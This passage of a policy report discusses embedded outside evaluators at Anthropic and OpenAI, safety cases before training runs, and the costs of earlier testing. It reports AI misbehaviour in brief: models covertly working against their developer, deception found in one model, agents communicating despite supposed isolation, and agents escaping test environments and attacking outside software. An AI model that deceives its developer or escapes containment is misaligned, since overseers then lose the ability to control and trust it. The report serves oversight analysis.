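| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, with access like that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Limited | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Two reports, subject to redactions |
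| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models | Nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | "Deep access", not further defined | Will publish findings |

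Apollo's work comes closest to testing for loss of control. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will check whether training rewarded subversion, whether demanding tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement prevents them from publishing results about it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The publishing restriction matters most for the timing argument, because it means the public will learn only about models it can already use.

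Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

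Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, since bank examiners work for the state and a bank can't choose them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, as the White House Accord allows, and the evaluators have no power to stop a training run.

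### Safety cases before training

A company can also require its researchers to argue that a training run is safe before it goes ahead. This argument is called a safety case, a method that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* traces to safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it doesn't claim that its present documents meet the standards of aviation or nuclear power.

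OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review each safety case, and that each should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

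The September guidelines did not cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a wider process, with one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI also said the responsible approach for now was to train frontier models without live internet access.

OpenAI's managers would make these decisions, and they have commercial reasons to let a run continue. Their vetoes matter most if outsiders can check the evidence. Transluce will see some safety case documents, but the published guidelines don't give any government the right to read or reject them.

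A few hours after Amodei published his proposal, OpenAI published its own. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it would require companies to prove that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI did not specify how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do.

A safety case might have helped before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI would have had to show that its agents couldn't communicate, and a sceptical reviewer might have asked for a test. But OpenAI believed that the agents were isolated, and a safety case that repeated this belief would have been wrong.

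### Objections to testing earlier

Earlier checks add expense and delay. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter research environments caused "significant costs and delays", and that its monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Waiting periods could be a greater burden. If a company produced a new model every four months and used each to build the next, a wait of 60 to 90 days could stretch the cycle to six or seven months. A company that waits while its competitors don't will fall behind, which is the best argument for applying such rules to everyone.

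Unreleased models are also valuable to thieves, and giving outsiders access creates more ways to steal them. Anthropic reduces this danger by giving METR's staff company hardware and office space, and officials could work the same way. Trade secrets are harder to protect because the evidence for a risk may be confidential. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Government secrecy rules could make companies more willing to share, but the public would learn less.

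Governments may also lack the staff for this work. After the Hugging Face attack, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they considered unreliable. They also used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That sum would equal 4 percent of CAISI's annual budget. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that even METR's six people can audit a frontier laboratory (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). An agency that must follow several companies' training runs would need far more staff than one that tests finished models. Licensed private testers could fill some of the gap, but they might depend on the companies that pay them.

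Testing earlier can itself cause harm. The Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's break-ins and UK AISI's own incident all happened during tests. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. A model part-way through training may also be less aligned than the released version, and OpenAI says it therefore relies more on isolation and monitoring during training. Officials who asked for a model at that stage would need containment at least as good. The October guidance on control incidents was largely an attempt to describe what such containment involves.

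### What a test at release can still do

Release still matters, because it may give millions of people a model that a few thousand employees had used, and a rare fault in an agent will then have many more chances to appear. Officials who find the fault before the launch can't undo what it did inside the company, but they can still reduce the harm it does outside.

Their findings can also help with the next model, because developers reuse much of their earlier work. OpenAI hopes to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model as the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so its testers can check those models for the deception they found in that one. They could tell that GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse only by comparing it with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also turned the failures it saw during internal use in July into new evaluations, which it can run on later models before anyone uses them.

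A good result is a less reliable guide to later models. In UK AISI's simulations, GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on outside software, but GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did and GPT-6 Astra did so far more often. Testing only GPT-5.5 would have given officials no warning about Astra, but testing Sol would have given them a reason to ask OpenAI how it was containing the next model during its training.
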